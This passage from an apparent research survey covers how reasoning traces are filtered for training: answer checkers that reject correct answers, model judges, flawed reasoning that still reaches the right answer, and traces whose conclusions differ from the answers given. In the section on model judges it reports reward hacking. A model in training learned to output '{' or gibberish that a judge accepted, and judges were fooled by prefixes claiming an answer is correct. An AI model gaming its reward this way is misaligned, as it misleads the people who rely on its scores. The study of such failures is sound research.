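| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 48 | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 172 | 9 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140 | 35 | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 122 | 48 | 39% |

An answer check correctly rejects these 140 traces, about a quarter of the wrong responses, because their final answers were wrong. A check that searched the whole trace for the correct answer would have accepted all of them.

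Mizumoto and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because a literal search misses correct answers that are worded differently. But the search can also overcount. It can match an answer by accident, particularly in Japanese, which has no spaces between words, and it would count a correct final answer as wrong if its form wasn't listed. A model is also likely to list many candidate answers to a riddle, so the rates may be lower for problems it solves by calculation.

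### Right answers in another form

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of the automatic checks used in RLVR. They found that rule-based answer checkers, which compare answers using fixed rules rather than a language model, mostly err by rejecting correct answers.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Prime Verifier, a widely used program for scoring responses. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote four responses to each of about 250,000 mathematics problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer. Two language models reread these and agreed that 87,000 of them, or 38.5 percent, were correct, so the study counted those as wrongful rejections. A manual review of 200 of the 87,000 found only one that Prime Verifier had been right to reject. The true number of wrongful rejections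 may be higher, because the count leaves out any correct response that either model failed to recognise.

The 38 percent is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all responses. Wrongful rejections were closer to 9 percent of the roughly one million responses the model wrote.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based checkers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. They measured each checker's recall, which here means the share of correct answers it accepts, not token recall. A checker's precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. The standard for correctness was GPT-4o's verdicts, which agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample of 1,000.

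| Checker | Recall, average of four mathematics sets | Recall, Skywork-OR1 (the hardest for the checkers) | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Precision was at least 0.99 on mathematics and 0.98 on science, so the answers these checkers accepted were very rarely wrong. VERL, which mostly compares strings, had the lowest recall. The other two interpret formulas, but rule-based checkers still rejected answers such as 45° when the gold answer was π/4.

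Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *General-Reasoner*. Of 50,000 answers that Gemini-2.0-Flash judged correct, a rule-based checker built on Math-Verify accepted 22.2 percent, while a small language model they trained as a checker accepted 78.7 percent. In one example, the rule-based checker rejected "4.9 N·m" because the gold answer was "4.9 J", although a newton-metre of work is a joule. Lists and free-text answers caused the most problems.

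The comparison favours the trained checker because it learned from Gemini's verdicts. Any wrong answer that Gemini accepted also counts against the rule-based checker. On science questions that Huang and colleagues took from Ma and colleagues' dataset, Math-Verify accepted 47 percent of the answers that GPT-4o judged correct. The measured rate therefore depends on the sample of answers and on the judge, even when the library is the same.

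How often a checker rejects correct answers also depends on its settings. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) rewrote gold answers without changing their value and ran them through four checker configurations, which accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the rewrites. When only the spacing or similar details changed, one Math-Verify configuration rejected 50.0 percent and another 37.2 percent, while a simple string-based checker rejected only 4.4 percent. But the string-based checker rejected 35.1 percent of rewritten square roots. These rates show where each checker is weak, but they don't measure how often it fails in practice, because real responses contain a different mix of variations. The study also found that one configuration accepted a wrong answer, 10,001 instead of 10,000, because it allowed a relative difference of 0.01 percent.

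### How much of the rejected pile is correct

Suppose a model writes 1,000 traces, 700 of them correct, and the checker has a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.99. It accepts 0.90 × 700 = 630 correct traces. These make up 99 percent of everything it accepts, so it accepts 630 / 0.99 ≈ 636 traces in total, about six of them wrong. It rejects the other 364, of which 70 (19 percent) are correct.

If a share *a* of the traces is right, and the checker has recall *r* and precision *p*, the correct share of the rejected pile is

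(1 − *r*)*a* / (1 − *ra*/*p*)

With the same checker, wrongful rejections make up about 4 percent of all rejections when 30 percent of the traces are right, and about half when 90 percent are right. The share rises because a better model produces fewer wrong answers to reject. This checker would produce Xu and colleagues' figure of 38.5 percent with a model that is right about 86 percent of the time, so their result fits well with Huang and colleagues' recall figures, even though it sounds much worse.

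### Which correct traces go missing

A builder can't replace the 70 lost traces simply by drawing more, because rejection depends on how the answer is written. In Xu and colleagues' audit, the most common cause was ordinary language in the gold answer or the response, followed by formatting, such as missing spaces, and notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. For problems from CN_K12, a collection of Chinese school mathematics, more than half of the rejected responses were correct. The surviving data therefore contains too many bare numbers and simple formulas, and too few answers with words, units or lists.

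Rejections of correct answers also cluster by question. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which checker failures had a correlation of 0.53 across eight responses to the same question, where 0 means no clustering and 1 means the responses all fail or all pass. The difficulty of the question may explain part of this. If a checker rejected 10 percent of correct responses, it would reject all eight correct responses to a question once in 100 million questions if each rejection were independent, but once in ten if rejection depended entirely on the question.

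If the checker rejects every correct response to a question, it looks as if the model could not solve it. At one stage of Xu and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the checker found no correct response for 50 percent of the questions, while the language-model judges found none for 35 percent.

Checkers reject more correct answers when the problems are harder. Math-Verify's recall fell from 0.95 on the MATH dataset to 0.88 on Skywork-OR1. Huang and colleagues also found lower recall on answers from stronger models, which they attribute to complex problems that only those models can solve. Gupta and Joshi report that a checker rejected 49.0 percent of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent of those to the easiest quarter. However, that checker had no gold answer to compare with, so its task was harder than an ordinary answer check.

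Token limits add a bias against long traces. Qwen3-8B averaged about 5,300 tokens on MATH-500 and 16,100 on AIME, so a limit that barely affects MATH-500 removes many AIME attempts. Longer responses in Althoubi's data were also more likely to be wrong, and a higher limit would not have made all of them correct. Still, the hard problems that remain in the data will tend to have unusually short solutions.

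### What model judges repair and what they break

Some filters, such as OCC-RAG's, send answers that the rules reject to a language model. On Skywork-OR1, Huang and colleagues measured a recall of 0.877 and a precision of 0.988 for Math-Verify alone. Adding a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model raised recall to 0.903 but lowered precision to 0.954, so the share of accepted answers that were wrong rose from about one in 80 to one in 22. Using Ma and colleagues' trained checker instead raised recall much more, to 0.976, and lowered precision less, to 0.980.

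A model judge used without rules can reject more correct answers and accept more wrong ones than a rule-based checker. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones. Of the 1,000 traces in the example above, that judge would accept about 587 correct ones and 101 wrong ones, so 15 percent of the accepted traces would have wrong answers. Most model judges in the review tend to accept answers, but AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong responses and rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones.

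Judges can also accept text that is not an answer. Huang and colleagues tested them with empty symbols, gibberish and prefixes that claim the answer is correct, among other tricks. One type of trick fooled Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B 77.9 percent of the time. xVerify-3B, a specialised checker that gives its verdict without writing reasoning first, resisted almost all the tricks.

In reinforcement learning, a model can discover these weaknesses by trial and error. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with Math-Verify as the reward and reached an average of 55.0 percent on six mathematics benchmarks. Adding the 1.5-billion-parameter judge raised the average to 57.3 percent. They then fine-tuned the judge on labelled examples, which improved its precision and recall on a fixed test set, but the model trained with it averaged only 55.6 percent. After about 450 training steps, the model began to submit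 a single "{" or long strings of gibberish, which the judge accepted. The reward rose sharply while the share of responses that GPT-4o judged correct fell.

This risk is lower when a builder filters a single fixed batch of traces, because the model that wrote them could not adapt to the judge. It grows if the builder trains the model on the traces that pass, samples new ones from the trained model, and filters those with the same judge.

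## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Even a program that reads every answer perfectly will accept some traces with flawed reasoning, such as the egg trace, whose errors cancel (4 × 12 = 46, and 46 − 4 = 42). Training a model on these traces gives it examples of bad steps paired with a right answer. The number of such traces depends on how often the model reasons validly and how often its invalid reasoning still reaches the gold answer.

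### How invalid reasoning reaches the right answer

If the egg question comes with the options 36, 40, 42 and 48, a model that has lost count of the eggs still has a one in four chance of picking the right answer at random.

Errors can cancel, as they did above, or a wrong method can happen to give the right answer. *EntroCoT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a trace that computes the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of *n* values) when the question asks for the ordinary average. The two are equal if all the values are the same.

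A model may also repeat an answer, or a type of answer, from its training text. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested models on riddles that depend on a trick and on questions that contain no trick. Claude Opus 4.6 got 98.8 percent of the riddles right but only 30.1 percent of the questions without a trick, and it looked for a trick in 77.8 percent of those questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked for a trick in only 3.4 percent of them and got 91.1 percent right. A model that always looks for a trick will do well on ordinary riddles whether or not it takes the wording into account.

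In mathematics, models often reach conclusions without proving them. Asked for the smallest value of *x* + 1/*x* for positive *x*, a model may try *x* = 1, 2 and 3, get 2, 2.5 and 3.33, and conclude that the answer is 2. The answer is right, but three trials do not rule out a smaller value at some other *x*.

Finally, a model can write a wrong step and then ignore it, as in "4 × 12 = 46. 48 − 6 = 42." No written step produces the 48, so the model must have got it some other way. This trace is unfaithful as well as invalid, and a reader can see that from the text alone. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studies recovery from such mistakes by inserting them deliberately. GPT-5 writes the opening of a solution, makes an arithmetic mistake without hinting at it, and stops, so that the researchers can see whether another model recovers.

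Labels for these cases overlap. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) uses a rubric that labels any right answer with wrong or irrelevant reasoning a "lucky guess". A count of lucky guesses under this rubric would therefore also include remembered answers and answers reached through errors that cancel out.

A trace with flawed reasoning can also pass the check when the reference answer is itself wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, which found 16 whose reference answer was wrong or physically impossible. A trace that matches a wrong reference answer must either contain a mistake or get the answer from somewhere other than sound reasoning.

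### The share that guessing would produce

Let *v* be the share of traces with valid reasoning and *g* the chance that an invalid trace hits the gold answer anyway. Suppose that every valid trace passes. Then valid passes make up a share *v* of all traces, flawed passes make up (1 − *v*)*g*, and the flawed share of everything that passes is

(1 − *v*)*g* / (*v* + (1 − *v*)*g*)

| Valid traces | Chance of a hit | Valid passes per 1,000 traces | Flawed passes per 1,000 traces | Flawed share of passes |
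|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25% (four options) | 600 | 100 | 14% |
| 20% | 25% (four options) | 200 | 200 | 50% |
| 20% | 1% | 200 | 8 | 4% |

With four-option questions, the chains that pass the check can therefore include few with invalid reasoning if the questions are easy for the model, and many if they are hard. Questions with many possible answers largely avoid this problem, as long as invalid reasoning amounts to guessing.

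Yes-or-no questions should be the worst case, with *g* at about one half. In *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2024) had a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model answer questions from StrategyQA, each of which requires combining several facts. GPT-4, which also received the relevant facts, judged the reasoning. The model answered correctly 59 percent of the time, but GPT-4 found valid reasoning in only 19 percent of the correct solutions. So 11 percent of all solutions were correct with valid reasoning, and 48 percent were correct without it. Of the solutions without valid reasoning, 54 percent reached the right answer, close to the expected one half.

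Multiple-choice mathematics fits less well. *Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA* (Schumann and Riezler, 2025) reports how often Llama 3 1B chose the right option and how often a model judge found the reasoning behind those right choices valid. If *a* is the share of right answers and *u* the share of those with valid reasoning, the formula above gives *g* = *a*(1 − *u*) / (1 − *au*). The fifth column of the next table is calculated this way and is approximate, because the judge saw traces for only 200 questions per dataset.

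| Dataset | Options | Right answers | Valid reasoning among right answers | Invalid traces that hit the answer | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 5 | 41.9% | 47.0% | 28% | 20% |
| MATH | 4 | 45.1% | 45.7% | 31% | 25% |
| GSM8K | 6 | 55.6% | 66.0% | 30% | 17% |

Invalid traces beat blind guessing on all three datasets. One likely reason is that an invalid trace can be mostly right. It may get far enough to rule out some options, or contain a single error that doesn't affect the result. The options can also help. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) tests this by withholding the question and asking models to choose from the options alone. If a model can rule out two of four options, *g* rises to 50 percent. With 60 percent valid traces, that raises the share of passes with invalid traces from 14 to 25 percent.

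The assumption can also fail in the other direction. Exam writers often choose wrong options that match common mistakes, such as 48 for anyone who forgets the broken eggs. Invalid reasoning often leads to those options, so *g* falls below the guessing rate.

### What annotators found in traces that passed

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known human count of right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families solved problems from four mathematics datasets. Annotators with doctoral-level training, who could consult reference solutions, then looked for the earliest wrong step in each solution. Three annotators read every solution. If they disagreed, others joined until three agreed, and the researchers dropped the solution if no three of five annotators agreed.

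| Dataset | Level | Correct-answer solutions | With an error in the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 200 | 3.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 500 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 500 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 500 | 51.8% |

These models are now two years old, so the percentages are out of date, but the pattern is still informative. The error rate rose with difficulty for every model, and no single model accounted for the increase.

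Guessing cannot explain the last row. The problems did not come with a short list of options, so *g* should be close to zero. Suppose a model got 30 percent of the Omni-MATH problems right. With 51.8 percent of those solutions flawed, the formula implies that its invalid traces reached the gold answer 18 percent of the time, far too often for blind guesses at an olympiad answer. Many of these traces were probably near misses that had most of a solution but a bad or missing step. This fits the definition of an error in *ProcessBench*, which includes leaving out a necessary condition or justification. A trace that finds the right maximum without proving it counts as flawed, though many builders would be happy to keep it.

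A 2025 review applied a stricter standard, grading whole solutions by hand for 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) report in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that the review found that only 12.5 percent of the right answers from OpenAI's o1 came with a fully correct solution, and none of those from DeepSeek R1 did.

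Reinforcement learning produces far more traces than people can read, so Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, used the model Qwen3-32B as the judge. They sampled rollouts (the traces a model writes during training) from three models on a large set of mathematics problems. The judge found flawed reasoning in 20 to 40 percent of the rollouts with correct answers. These flawed rollouts were most common on problems the model rarely solved, as the formula predicts.

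Revalor, Rehman and Pal (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?*, compared majority voting over 20 sampled traces with a method that turns each trace into a graph of linked facts and picks the trace most similar to the others. They audited each method's wins, meaning the questions it got right and the other got wrong. The paper calls a win "faithful" if the reasoning is logically sound, so it is measuring validity. On average, the reasoning was sound in 57.6 percent of majority voting's wins and 79.5 percent of the graph method's. For Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions, the figures were 40 and 100 percent.

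This comparison is weak evidence of how common flawed passes are overall, because it excludes every question on which the two methods agreed. It also doesn't clearly favour either method, because a majority win counts as sound if most of the traces behind the vote are sound, while a graph win depends on a single trace. Still, it shows that agreement among samples does not guarantee valid reasoning, which matters to anyone who uses votes in place of a gold answer.

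### Do stronger models have the same problem?

On the same question, a better model should produce fewer right answers with invalid reasoning, because more of its traces are valid. Schumann and Riezler found this pattern on AQuA, where the judge found invalid reasoning in 53 percent of right-answer traces from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 18.5 percent of those from the 8-billion-parameter version.

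Arkoudas and Batzoglou find that the same trend extends to much stronger models. In one of their tasks, a model checks 300 short proofs in formal logic, half of them wrong. It must say whether each proof is correct and, if not, identify the first error and its type. A program marks the answers, so the result doesn't depend on a model judge. The table compares scores on the full task with scores on the yes-or-no verdict alone. The last column divides the difference by the verdict score, which gives roughly the share of right verdicts that lacked a right explanation.

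| Model | Right verdict | Right verdict and explanation | Share without a right explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 94% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 92% | 3% |
| o3 | 92% | 82% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 47% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 23% | 55% |

Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that the best models rely less on superficial patterns. They contrast this with a 2024 study of older models, in which the gap between answers and reasoning grew with model size. They also warn that the top models score close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a gap. Dividing by the verdict score partly corrects for this, and the trend remains. However, a right verdict on a correct proof needs no explanation, so only half of the items test the reasons. Also, the task measures how well a model checks someone else's proof, which is not quite the same as whether its own trace is valid.

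On harder problems, frontier models still produce many solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looks for shortcuts in solutions to difficult science problems. An automated auditor flagged the solutions, and experts with PhDs, who did not know its verdicts, labelled 300 of them. The study used these labels to correct the auditor's rates. For the three strongest models, the estimated rate of shortcuts rose from 31 to about 37 percent in mathematics, from 13 to 22 percent in physics and from 21 to 38 percent in chemistry.

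The correction has to count missed cases as well as false alarms. If an auditor flags 20 percent of solutions, is right about 80 percent of those, and misses shortcuts in 20 percent of the rest, the true rate of shortcuts is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 percent, well above the 20 percent flagged. An uncorrected rate from a lenient auditor can therefore make a model look much better than it is.

The two 2026 results are compatible. Short logic proofs are now easy for the best models and frontier science problems are not, so the difference resembles the one between GSM8K and Omni-MATH in 2024. Progress seems to have raised the difficulty at which correct answers with flawed reasoning become common, and builders keep moving to harder problems because easy ones are no longer very useful.

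### Weighting questions by solvability

The remedy that takes the least work doesn't involve checking the steps. Schumann and Riezler estimate how likely it is that a model can solve a multiple-choice question better than by guessing, and trust its right answers only to that extent. They first assume that every success rate *μ* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. They then sample *G* traces, of which *c* give the right answer, and update the distribution of *μ* to Beta(1 + *c*, 1 + *G* − *c*). The solvability of a question with *n* options is the probability that *μ* is greater than 1/*n*.

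With 32 traces and five options, guessing would give about six right answers. The question's solvability is 3 percent if the model gets two right, 50 percent if it gets six right, and 95 percent if it gets ten right.

The researchers used each question's solvability in two ways. First, they trained a reward model, which scores traces without seeing the gold answer. They labeled each training trace that reached the right answer with the question's solvability instead of the usual 1. They then used the model's scores to pick one of several traces that led to the same answer. For Llama 3 1B on AQuA, the chosen trace was valid 70.0 percent of the time, compared with 67.3 percent for an ordinary reward model and 47.0 percent for a random choice.

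Among the simpler methods in that comparison, picking the longest trace gave valid reasoning only 26.0 percent of the time. Another, a score designed to measure faithfulness by how early the model could already give its answer, did worse than random selection for both models on all three datasets. A trace can be valid even if the model didn't need it, so filtering for either validity or faithfulness may work against the other.

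In the second use, they multiplied the reinforcement learning signal by solvability. The usual signal for a right answer is largest when all the other samples are wrong, which is when the right answer is most likely to be a fluke. With the weighting, 65.0 percent of right answers on AQuA had valid reasoning, compared with 63.7 percent without it. On MATH, the shares were 50.0 percent with the weighting and 46.3 percent without it. Accuracy improved by less than one point on each dataset.

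Weighting by solvability corrects for lucky guesses across many traces, but it cannot identify a single bad trace. If a model reliably solves a question, a trace whose errors cancel out keeps nearly full weight. The method also needs a known guessing rate, which open-ended questions don't have.

### Testing each step with rollouts

EntroCoT tests whether a trace makes progress. It first cuts the trace where the original model's next-token predictions were most uncertain. A smaller model continues from each cut several times, and EntroCoT records how often these continuations reach the gold answer. It leaves out the last segment, which may state the answer. It keeps the trace only if the success rate never falls from one cut to the next.

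Suppose a trace begins with "Mira has 4 boxes of 12 eggs" and goes on with "4 × 12 = 46". Most continuations that start after the first step will reach the right answer, 42. Many that start after the second step will subtract 6 from 46 and get 40. The share that reach 42 therefore falls, and the program drops the trace.

However, the rule doesn't compare the first segment with the bare question, so it can't detect a drop in the success rate caused by a mistake there. If the trace opens with "4 × 12 = 46" and the next segment says "She broke 4", the success rate goes up because 46 − 4 gives the right answer, 42, and the trace with cancelling errors would pass. This could matter in practice, since many of the errors in *ProcessBench* came in the first few steps. The geometric mean example would probably pass too, because anyone who continues with that formula will get the right number.

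Good traces can fail by chance. If the true success rate is 50 percent at two neighbouring cuts and the program samples eight continuations from each, the second estimate will be lower than the first about 40 percent of the time.

Even so, training on the filtered data worked better. Li and colleagues reduced NuminaMath from 859,000 worked solutions to 480,000. Average accuracy over six test sets was 35.2 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, up from 32.5 with the full collection, and 46.1 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, up from 40.9. With random cuts, the averages were 33.1 and 40.7 percent, so most of the benefit depended on where the program cut the traces.

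### Judges that read the steps

A model judge can look for any kind of error, including leaps and ignored steps that rollouts miss. PathFinder's second filter works this way. *Learning from Diverse Reasoning Paths with Routing and Collaboration* uses a filter that combines a judge with the answer check, and tested the filter by removing it. Without the filter, the average score over three test sets fell from 69.6 to 56.1 percent for one student model, Gemma-7B, and by about four points for another, Mistral-7B. Because the judge and the answer check were removed together, the experiment doesn't show how much the judge added.

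Comparing two traces may be easier for a judge than grading one. Kawabata and Sugawara ran a knockout tournament among traces with the right answer. In each match, the model that wrote the traces compared two of them several times, alternating their order, and the trace it chose more often advanced. They used the winners to train a verifier, a model that scores solutions, and tested it on sets of five: one valid solution, two with the right answer but invalid reasoning, and two with the wrong answer. Random choice would find the valid solution 20 percent of the time.

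| Verifier's training traces | ARC-Challenge (science) | DROP (reading) | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trace with the right answer | 38.9% | 36.0% | 30.1% |
| Tournament winners | 53.1% | 40.9% | 39.0% |

The verifier trained on winners still picked the wrong solution about half the time or more. Kawabata and Sugawara also caution that repeated comparisons can amplify a judge's bias toward longer text, which is worrying because the longest traces did so badly in Schumann and Riezler's test.

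FAPO uses a judge during reinforcement learning to identify solutions that reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. When Ding and colleagues treated all of these as wrong answers, their model improved more slowly at first but later did better on competition problems. They argue that a weak model can rarely produce a valid solution, so rewarding a flawed one at least moves it towards the right answer, but that once the model can solve the problem properly, the same reward preserves the flawed reasoning. Under ordinary training, the share of correct rollouts with flawed reasoning stayed near 30 percent even as accuracy rose.

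Their remedy gives a valid pass a reward of 1, a flawed pass 0 and a wrong answer −1. The training method compares each reward with the average for the same question. Suppose eight traces include one valid pass, two flawed passes and five wrong answers. The average is −0.5, so the flawed passes are above average and the model learns to produce more of them. Later there may be five valid passes, two flawed passes and one wrong answer. The average is then +0.5, so the flawed passes are below average and the model learns to produce fewer of them. The switch happens automatically when valid passes begin to outnumber wrong answers. On two years of the AIME competition and on GPQA-Diamond, the resulting models outperformed models trained the ordinary way at nearly every checkpoint.

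### How reliable the judges are

Published figures for how well judges agree with human labels vary widely. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. GPT-4's labels for 100 traces had a kappa of 0.62 with Kawabata and Sugawara's own. In Revalor and colleagues' audit, Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.91 with the human annotator, though on short traces of three to six steps. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, the first version of the auditor agreed with the experts 71.6 percent of the time.

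Long traces are harder to check. *ARBOR* (2026) automatically flags five kinds of failure in long chains of thought, and its human annotators confirmed 110 of 176 flagged steps, or 63 percent. Ding and colleagues found that many judges catch most flawed passes but are too critical, rejecting valid ones over trifles such as an unsimplified fraction. They trained a 4-billion-parameter judge that was fast enough to use in training, and rewarded it for locating the error as well as for its verdict so that it could not succeed by guessing "flawed". However, its training labels came from Qwen3-32B, so it may have learned that model's mistakes.

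A judge is also more useful when more of the traces that pass the answer check have flawed reasoning. If 300 of 1,000 passing traces are flawed, a judge that catches 80 percent of the flawed ones and wrongly rejects 20 percent of the valid ones removes 240 flawed traces and 140 valid ones, so 63 percent of its rejections are right. The flawed share drops from 30 percent to about 10 percent. If only 35 of the 1,000 are flawed, as on GSM8K in 2024, the same judge removes 28 flawed traces and 193 valid ones. A builder might reasonably use the judge only for hard problems.

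People disagree more about what counts as an error when problems are hard. In Zheng and colleagues' study, the first three annotators agreed on 96 percent of the GSM8K solutions whose final label was "no error" and 48 percent of the Omni-MATH solutions whose final label was an error. The study dropped about 30 percent of all solutions because the annotators never reached agreement, so a judge's score against the remaining labels leaves out many of the most difficult cases.

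## When a trace concludes one thing and the model answers another

The conclusion stated in a trace does not always match the answer the model gives. Unlike an answer check, comparing the two requires no gold answer. The table shows the possible outcomes for the egg problem, whose gold answer is 42.

| Trace concludes | Model answers | Do they match? | Check on the trace | Check on the delivered answer |
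|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 42 | yes | keeps | keeps |
| 42 | 48 | no | keeps | rejects |
| 48 | 42 | no | rejects | keeps |
| 40 | 40 | yes | rejects | rejects |
| 40 | 48 | no | rejects | rejects |
| nothing | 42 | nothing to compare | rejects | keeps |

If developers check only the final answer, they keep both the trace whose reasoning leads to 48 and the trace that reaches no conclusion, because both are followed by the correct answer, 42. Training on the first trace gives the model an example of reasoning to 48 and then answering 42.

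### How often the two differ

Cao and colleagues measured these mismatches in four Qwen vision-language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They first trained the models with RLVR, rewarding only the right answer and the right format. GPT-5 then extracted the conclusion from each trace and the answer from the answer field, and compared them. For the test sets, the researchers withheld the gold answer from GPT-5 so that it would not bias the comparison. They counted a trace without a definite answer as a mismatch.

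In one example, the question is which of three overlapping shapes contain a kangaroo. The trace concludes that the kangaroo is in the square and the triangle but not the circle. The model then answers B, the option for the circle and the square but not the triangle. B is correct, so a check on the delivered answer would keep the trace.

Between 8 and 16 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's responses had a mismatch, depending on the test set. Across the four models, mismatches were generally rarer in spatial tasks, where the model can often read the answer straight from the image, than in mathematics and puzzles. They persisted throughout training and often became more common.

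The smallest model, Qwen2-VL-2B, answered 51 percent of the questions correctly on a set of visual puzzles called PuzzleVQA, but its mismatch rate was 100 percent. A trace that never names an option also counts as a mismatch, so this rate does not mean that every trace argued for a different answer. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models often write incomplete or empty reasoning.

On the same puzzles, the 7B model gave the right answer with a matching trace in 62.6 percent of its responses and with a mismatched trace in 12.9 percent. A check on the answer the model gave would keep both groups, or 75.5 percent of the responses, and about one in six of those would have a trace that did not lead to the answer. Mismatched responses were right 78 percent of the time and matching ones 75 percent, so a mismatch did not predict a wrong answer.

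Among mismatched responses across models and tasks, the delivered answer was right more often than the trace's conclusion. One would expect this from training that rewards only the delivered answer. Some of the difference may also come from the counting rule, which never counts a missing conclusion as right.

The rates are less certain for MathVision, a set of math problems with images. Cao and colleagues report a mismatch rate of 15.8 percent for the 7B model, but in their breakdown of its responses, 60.7 percent fall in the mismatched groups. The lower rate covers only responses the judge could evaluate, which may explain part of the difference.

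### Rewarding agreement

To reduce mismatches, Cao and colleagues added a second reward during training. A small classifier, trained on about 72,000 responses labelled by GPT-5, reads the question and the trace and estimates the probability that they support the answer the model gave. On held-out responses, its labels matched GPT-5's 97 percent of the time for puzzles but only 81 percent for mathematics, where it missed about a quarter of the mismatches.

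Let *t* be a response's reward for the task and *c* its reward for consistency. The signal that the model learns from is

*α* × (*t* − mean of *t*) / (spread of *t*) + *β* × (*c* − mean of *c*) / (spread of *c*)

The means and spreads (standard deviations) cover the responses to one question, and *α* and *β* are weights. Scaling the two rewards separately lets *β* limit the influence of consistency late in training, when all the responses to a question may be right and *t* no longer varies. If *t* and *c* were added before scaling, the combined score would then depend entirely on consistency. For the 7B model, *α* was 1 and *β* was 0.5 or less.

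| Test set | Mismatch, standard training | Mismatch, with consistency reward | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, with consistency reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench (spatial) | 8.1% | 7.4% | 77.8% | 78.2% |
| MathVista | 9.9% | 6.5% | 67.9% | 69.3% |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 12.5% | 2.5% | 31.3% | 31.8% |
| MathVision | 15.8% | 8.3% | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| PuzzleVQA | 16.3% | 3.4% | 76.1% | 76.6% |

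The 7B model improved on every measure, and its mismatch rate fell most on the puzzles, where the classifier was most reliable. The smaller models had mixed results. On MathVision, the 2B model's mismatch rate rose from 47.0 to 54.8 percent and its accuracy fell. On PuzzleVQA, the 2B model's accuracy rose by 12 points while 99.9 percent of its responses still had a mismatch, so better agreement between trace and answer cannot explain the gain.

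Rewarding agreement more strongly lowered accuracy. Adding the two rewards together brought the 7B model's mismatch rate down to about 1 percent or less on three of the five sets, but its accuracy was lower on all five than when the rewards were scaled separately. Replacing the classifier with GPT-4o-mini also reduced mismatches on CVBench, but accuracy was 2.9 points lower, and in more responses the trace and the answer agreed but were wrong.

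A model can remove a mismatch by changing its answer to fit the trace or by changing the trace to fit the answer. In one of the examples, the model seems to have changed the trace. When asked whether a traffic cone or a trailer was closer to the camera, it originally reasoned that the cone looked smaller and so was farther away, then correctly answered "traffic cone". After training with the consistency reward, it again noted that the cone looked smaller, but took the cone's size and position as signs that it was closer. The trace now matches the answer, but the reasoning about size is no better.

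### Changing the conclusion of a trace

Counting mismatches shows how often a model departs from its own conclusion. Researchers can also change the conclusion and see whether the answer follows. Xiong, Qi and colleagues did this in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), using six open models on 198 GPQA-Diamond questions and 88 factual questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. They took finished traces, mostly from two other models, and inserted a different conclusion at the end. Some new conclusions were bare statements, and others came with a plausible argument written by GPT-4o-mini. The models then either answered immediately or wrote an explanation first. The table shows how often the answer followed the new conclusion, averaged over the four combinations.

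| Model | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 39.7% | 78.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.5% | 57.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 46.4% | 64.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40.8% | 81.8% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 29.9% | 49.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 19.5% | 13.4% |

The first four models learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, and the last two also went through RLVR. Skywork-OR1 started from the 32B model above it, so the fall from 81.8 to 49.6 percent on MMLU is a fairly direct measure of the extra training's effect.

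Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that a low rate is not necessarily a fault. If a long trace argues for A and one inserted sentence declares B, a model that answers A may be following the rest of the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, when the 32B R1 model wrote an explanation before answering, it followed 17 percent of the conclusions stated without an argument and 43 percent of those with one, so it did respond to reasons. The last sentence often did not determine the answer, but the experiment does not show whether the earlier steps did.

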